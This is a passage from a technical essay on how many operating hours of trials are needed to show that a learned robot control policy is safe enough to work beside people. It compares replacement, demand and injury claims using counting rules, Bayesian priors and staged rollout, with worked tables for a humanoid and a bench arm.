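Here q is the chance that a stop ends in a fall. With 0.5 stops an hour and a q of 1.8%, the rate for the easiest movements, the second term is 0.009 falls an hour, or about one every 110 hours. That figure is only an illustration, since the test deliberately chose bad moments and the movements weren't factory work. To keep the second term below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the limit for PL d, q would have to be below two in a million. Even if all 179,650 simulated stops had succeeded, the 95% upper bound on q would have been about 17 in a million, and that would hold only for the simulator.

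Because the second term grows with D, the quality of the policy that does the work matters for a humanoid, unlike for event A at the bench. Halving the number of stops halves the number of falls. A fall hurts people only if they are close enough, and the stopping policy can't detect people nearby because its inputs describe only the robot's own body. The builder can place the light curtain far enough away that the robot can't reach anyone even if it keeps walking for a moment and then falls. That protects people without a certified stop, but it means nobody can work beside the robot.

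## How many hours of evidence use alongside people would need

A light curtain can keep people away from a humanoid that might fall over, but the assembler at the bench has to work within the arm's reach. The number of trial hours the builder needs first depends on what the builder wants to claim:

- **Replacement claim:** the policy is as reliable as a safety function and could protect the assembler by itself.
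- **Demand claim:** the policy errs rarely enough for a certified safety function to catch its errors.
- **Injury claim:** the whole robot, including its safety functions, injures people no more often than present work does.

### Millions of hours for the replacement claim

Safety functions on a typical industrial arm need PL d, which means less than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. By the 3/n rule, a policy would have to run for 3 million hours without a hazardous event to support the same rate with 95% confidence. Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate the failure-free hours needed for software. The table below adds the hours needed if one event occurs, and the time 100 robots would take if each ran 4,000 hours a year, or two shifts a day.

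| Rate to show, per hour | PL with that limit | Hours with no event | Hours with one event | 100 robots, no event | 100 robots, one event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁵ | b | 300,000 | 470,000 | 9 months | 14 months |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | d | 3 million | 4.7 million | 7.5 years | 12 years |
| Below 10⁻⁷ | e | 30 million | 47 million | 75 years | 119 years |

A single hazardous event adds 58% to the hours needed, provided the builder planned for it before the trial. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% with no events adds about as much.

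The whole fleet must run the same version of the policy throughout. If the builder retrains it every month, 100 robots collect about 33,000 hours per version, which supports a bound of 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The bound doesn't improve however long the fleet runs, because each retraining restarts the count. Reaching 10⁻⁶ within one month would take about 9,000 robots.

The example policy would fail long before then. It makes 0.5 hard contacts an hour, so it has a 2% chance of getting through an eight-hour shift without one. Passing would not by itself give a policy a PL, since ISO 13849-1 also sets requirements on architecture and diagnosis. Ladkin and Littlewood see significant obstacles to relying on statistical testing alone for software at SIL 2 or above.

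### A few hours for the demand claim

Three hours without a hard contact show that the policy makes fewer than one an hour. The earlier 20-hour trial, which had ten hard contacts, also showed this, with an upper bound of 0.85 an hour. A rate below one an hour is low enough for event A, because the certified force limit can handle a demand every hour.

More trials would help the builder little, because at such demand rates the force limit's own failures determine how often a contact goes unprotected. The demand claim takes little testing to support because component tests and calculations already provide the evidence for the force limit. The claim does not cover event B, the unsafe handover of a sharp tool.

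### The injury claim needs a benchmark

The German figures for 2024 work out to one accident causing more than three days off work in about 78,000 hours worked. To show that a robot injures people less often than this, the builder needs about 233,000 hours of people working beside it without such an injury. Collecting those hours would take 116 years at one bench, or seven months with 100 robots that always had somebody beside them.

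A robot has to be much safer than the benchmark to have a good chance of passing this test. If it injures people half as often, it has a 22% chance of completing 233,000 hours without an injury. If it injures them a tenth as often, the chance is 74%.

The benchmark is lenient because it covers falls, vehicles and every other cause of accidents. A robot that injured people at that rate would double the assembler's risk unless it removed some existing hazards. If the builder allows the robot to raise the present rate by only a tenth, the evidence required rises to 2.3 million hours, close to the 3 million for the replacement claim.

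### What changes the total

Only hours with a person within reach of a robot count as exposure. If people are within reach of the 100 robots for only 10% of their operating hours, the fleet collects 40,000 exposure hours a year instead of 400,000, and collecting the 233,000 needed for the injury claim takes almost six years. At the bench, where the assembler is within reach 80% of the time, collecting 3 million exposure hours takes 3.75 million operating hours.

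**Credit for avoidance and limited severity.** Most unsafe handovers don't cut anyone, and most cuts don't keep anyone off work for long. The bench example assumed that one unsafe handover in 50 causes a cut and that 15% of cuts lead to a long absence. A builder who accepts those figures can count more common events:

| What the builder counts | Rate to show, per hour | Clean hours |
|---|---|---|
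| Injuries with a long absence | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 233,000 |
| All cuts | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 35,000 |
| All unsafe handovers | 0.0043 | 700 |

The reduction in hours is more than 300-fold, but it depends entirely on the two assumed figures. The 15% is the share of cuts in Ohio insurance claims that led to more than a week off work, so the share that reaches Germany's three-day threshold may be higher. The one-in-50 chance that an unsafe handover cuts someone is invented. To show that the chance is no higher, the builder would need to stage about 150 unsafe handovers with a dummy knife, none of which would have cut anyone had the knife been real. Each bound can be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined claim holds with only 90% confidence.

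**Events that the safety function does not cover.** Suppose the builder wants fewer than 10⁻⁶ unprotected hazardous events an hour from events A and B together. The force limit lets through 10⁻⁷ an hour, which leaves 9 × 10⁻⁷ for event B. Showing that event B stays below that rate takes 3.3 million clean hours. Once the claim includes event B, a certified force limit does not reduce the number of trial hours the builder needs.

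### Why testing cannot reach very low rates

The best-known objection to such trials comes from aviation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so observing one failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. One failure would still give a very poor estimate of the rate.

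They also tested whether fixing faults as they appear would shorten the process. Engineers estimate this with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from a program's record of failures and repairs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs. But finding the last of those 23 faults would take about 340,000 years of testing, because by then the program would hardly ever fail.

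Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Total test time grew almost twelvefold while mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program.

Their main calculation concerns software that has not failed at all. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, then

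chance of t more hours without a failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is 50%, so after 100 clean hours at the bench, the next 100 have an even chance of being clean. For a 95% chance of a clean working year of 2,000 hours, the builder would first need 38,000 clean hours.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the argument to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that they do no worse, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To show with 95% confidence that they are 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test succeeds if they are, the cars would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. The same formula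 applied to the German accident rate gives 9.6 million hours, or 24 years for 100 robots.

More frequent outcomes require far fewer miles. Reported injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles, and 3.9 million miles without one are enough to demonstrate a rate that low. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list reply to the study, argued for counting crashes, because seat belts and air bags will still stop most crashes from killing anyone. He read from Kalra and Paddock's graph that this would take about 1 million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year. Martyn Thomas (2016) added in the same thread that the cars would have to encounter the same range of conditions as the human drivers, with the same frequency. For a robot on a bench, the equivalent of Bishop's suggestion is to count unsafe handovers instead of injuries.

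How far the objection applies to robots depends on the target failure rate. Butler and Finelli call a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability" and anything from there to 10⁻³ moderate. PL d falls in the moderate range. Demonstrating it by testing is expensive, and impractical for most builders because the software can't change during the tests, but the number of hours required is attainable, as it is not for aircraft. Waymo's 56.7 million driverless miles, reported in 2025, are about 15 times what Kalra and Paddock's injury comparison requires and a fifth of what their comparison of deaths requires.

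Butler and Finelli also consider speeding up the tests, which works for systems that receive inputs slowly. The bench arm makes 20 handovers an hour. If each takes 15 seconds, the arm could make 240 an hour without pauses, which would reduce 3 million hours of ordinary work to 250,000. A dummy hand would have to replace the assembler, so the trial would cover event B better than event A. Butler and Finelli point out that judging each result often takes longer than producing it. Even if a reviewer watched each 15-second clip only once, the review would take another 250,000 hours.

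### Combining operation with earlier evidence

All these calculations ignore whatever the builder knew beforehand. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on the same mailing list by a researcher who reworked the driving problem with colleagues, calls this unrealistic because nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that give some confidence before the first drive. Bayesian statistics can include that confidence, but the assessor must normally assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody has enough evidence to choose all those probabilities, and when trials produce few or no events, the choices can determine the result.

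Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) have the assessor state only two beliefs. One is the confidence θ that the true rate is at or below an engineering goal g, which is stricter than the rate r the assessor wants to claim. The other is the lowest physically plausible rate. Many probability distributions fit these beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

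When the trials contain no event, that distribution has only two points. The probability θ sits exactly at the goal, the worst value that still meets it. The rest sits just above r, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be. After n clean hours, the confidence in the claim is

θe^(−gn) / [θe^(−gn) + (1 − θ)e^(−rn)]

and the hours needed for 95% confidence are

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (r − g)

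Zhao and colleagues set r to the human death rate and g to a rate 100 times lower. With 90% prior confidence that the car meets the goal, the logarithm is 0.75 and the required distance is 69 million miles instead of 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, the distance rises to 476 million miles. The table applies the formula to a robot.

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Claim: below 10⁻⁶ per hour, goal 10⁻⁸ | Claim: event B below 0.002 per hour, goal 0.0002 |
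|---|---|---|
| 90% | 755,000 hours | 415 hours |
| 50% | 3.0 million hours | 1,640 hours |
| 10% | 5.2 million hours | 2,860 hours |
| Prior not used (3/n rule) | 3.0 million hours | 1,500 hours |

The method reduces the number of trials needed only if the builder is more than about 50% confident that the policy's hazard rate is already far below the claimed rate. No amount of operation without a hazardous event can support a claimed rate below the goal.

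Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on a simple safety subsystem that contains no machine learning and that engineers can verify conventionally. The force limit is such a subsystem for event A. For event B the builder has only the policy's development record and simulations. Prior confidence could also come from a supplier's track record. Littlewood and Strigini show that after n successes in n attempts, an observer with no other information should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successful policies out of eight would give 90%, but only if the supplier could show that each of them met the goal, which is the same problem the builder faces with the new policy.

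Strigini (2025) writes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses claiming accidents to be very improbable "are so often wrong". Engineers had verified both the early Space Shuttle software and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system at great expense, but the Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the Ariane 5 system was certain to destroy the rocket.

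With a strong prior, an event also adds more to the hours or miles needed. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, with one death and 90% prior confidence, a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles needs 3.9 billion miles. A Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand needs 1.15 billion. After a death, the worst case puts the 90% at the floor, because a car that good would almost never kill anyone, so the death counts heavily against it. For event B, with a floor of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the claim of 0.002 per hour needs 4,200 hours after one event, compared with 2,400 by counting alone. A floor of 10⁻⁸ raises this to 6,500 hours. The floor has no effect on a clean record, so an assessor may not think much about it until an event occurs.

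The calculation also assumes a constant rate of hazardous events, but retraining the policy can change that rate. Zhao and colleagues accept a constant rate for cars as a first approximation because a fixed safety subsystem may determine the overall rate even when the learned parts change. At the bench, that argument applies to event A at most.

### Staged rollout

A builder may be able to justify operating a robot for a limited period without making a claim about the hazard rate over its whole life. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate the chance of getting through such a period without a mishap. If that chance is high enough, operation continues, and the additional mishap-free hours justify a longer period or a larger fleet.

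In the simplest version, the assessor states a probability that the system has no flaw able to cause a mishap, and the method assumes the worst about the remaining probability. A very common flaw would already have appeared, and a very rare one will probably not appear, so the worst case lies in between. Suppose the bench has run for 400 hours without event B and the builder is 92% sure that the policy is flawless. For the next 2,000 hours, the worst case is a flaw that causes event B about once in 1,100 hours. Allowing for that possibility, there is still a 95% chance that event B will not occur in those hours.

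Bishop and colleagues call this future period the confidence horizon. Its length is a multiple of the past period of clean operation, and the multiple depends on the prior.

| Prior probability of no flaw | Horizon as a multiple of past operation | Further hours after 400 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 40,000 |
| 93% | 10 | 4,000 |
| 92% | 5 | 2,000 |
| 82% | 1 | 400 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 80 |
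| 7% | 0.04 | 16 |

Someone who is already 95% sure that the policy is flawless hardly needs the 400 hours of trials. The trials contribute more for someone who is between 50% and 92% sure. For an observer with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a horizon of 21 hours.

The supplier can cover the horizon with more robots instead of more time. Starting from 400 hours, a multiple of five allows a stage of 2,000 robot-hours, which is one bench for a working year or ten benches for five weeks. If no hazardous event occurs, the total reaches 2,400 hours and the next stage may last 12,000. Each full stage multiplies the total by six, so five such stages would take the supplier from 400 hours to 3.1 million.

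A growing fleet uses up its horizon in less calendar time. If a supplier adds robots at a constant rate and the multiple is five, one clean year supports about another year and a half. Bishop and colleagues also work through an example of a fleet that has five factory or mine vehicles for its first two years. If the supplier then adds ten a month, the horizon drops to ten months. If it instead adds three a month for a year and ten a month afterwards, the horizon stays at 15 months or more. A supplier can use such calculations to choose how fast to add robots while leaving time to react.

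The method works only if the system and its use stay the same, or if the supplier can show that any change did not make the system less safe. Bishop and colleagues expect this to hold for machines with well-understood tasks in factories and mines, where engineers traditionally avoid changing critical functions. A policy that its maker retrains every month doesn't fit that description. The early hours must also resemble the later ones, so a summer's record does not justify winter operation. A single mishap removes all the confidence gained from earlier hours.

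For a learned policy, the prior is the weakest part of the argument. Bishop and colleagues consider a substantial probability of no flaws plausible for very simple systems, such as a monitor that brakes for obstacles, but not generally for complex functions that depend on machine learning. They also accept the weaker belief that the rate is below some very low value, as long as a rate at that value would add almost no risk within the horizon.

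The example policy shows what happens if the prior is wrong. Its true rate for event B is 0.002 per hour, so it has a 45% chance of completing 400 clean hours. If it does, a builder who started out 92% sure that the policy was flawless would authorise 2,000 more hours with 95% confidence. Those hours have a 98% chance of containing at least one unsafe handover.

### The three claims at the bench

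The table gives the hours needed if counting is the only method. The hours for the injury claim depend on the rate of unsafe handovers and the assumed chances of a cut and of a long absence.

| Claim | What the trials must show | Clean hours | The example policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Events A and B together below 10⁻⁶ per exposure hour | 3 million | Fails, usually in the first shift |
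| Demand | Event A below one per hour | 3 | Passes, at 0.5 per hour |
| Injury, up to the present accident rate | Event B below 0.0043 per hour | 700 | Meets the limit, at 0.002 per hour |
| Injury, up to a tenth of that rate | Event B below 0.00043 per hour | 7,000 | Exceeds the limit almost fivefold |

A policy can meet the limit of 0.0043 unsafe handovers per hour and still fail a trial meant to prove it. The example policy has only a 25% chance of completing 700 hours without an unsafe handover. A better plan is to fix the trial at 4,000 hours and allow up to ten unsafe handovers, which keeps the 95% upper bound just below the limit. The policy would pass that trial about 80% of the time. Ten benches running the same version of the policy in single shifts would need ten weeks.

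Even then, the robot would cause about one injury causing a long absence from work every 167,000 hours, raising the assembler's present accident rate by nearly half. To keep the increase below a tenth, the builder needs either a policy that errs about five times less often or the cradle with the certified interlock. With the cradle, the builder only has to support the demand claim for a knife placed the wrong way round, which a few hours of trials can do.
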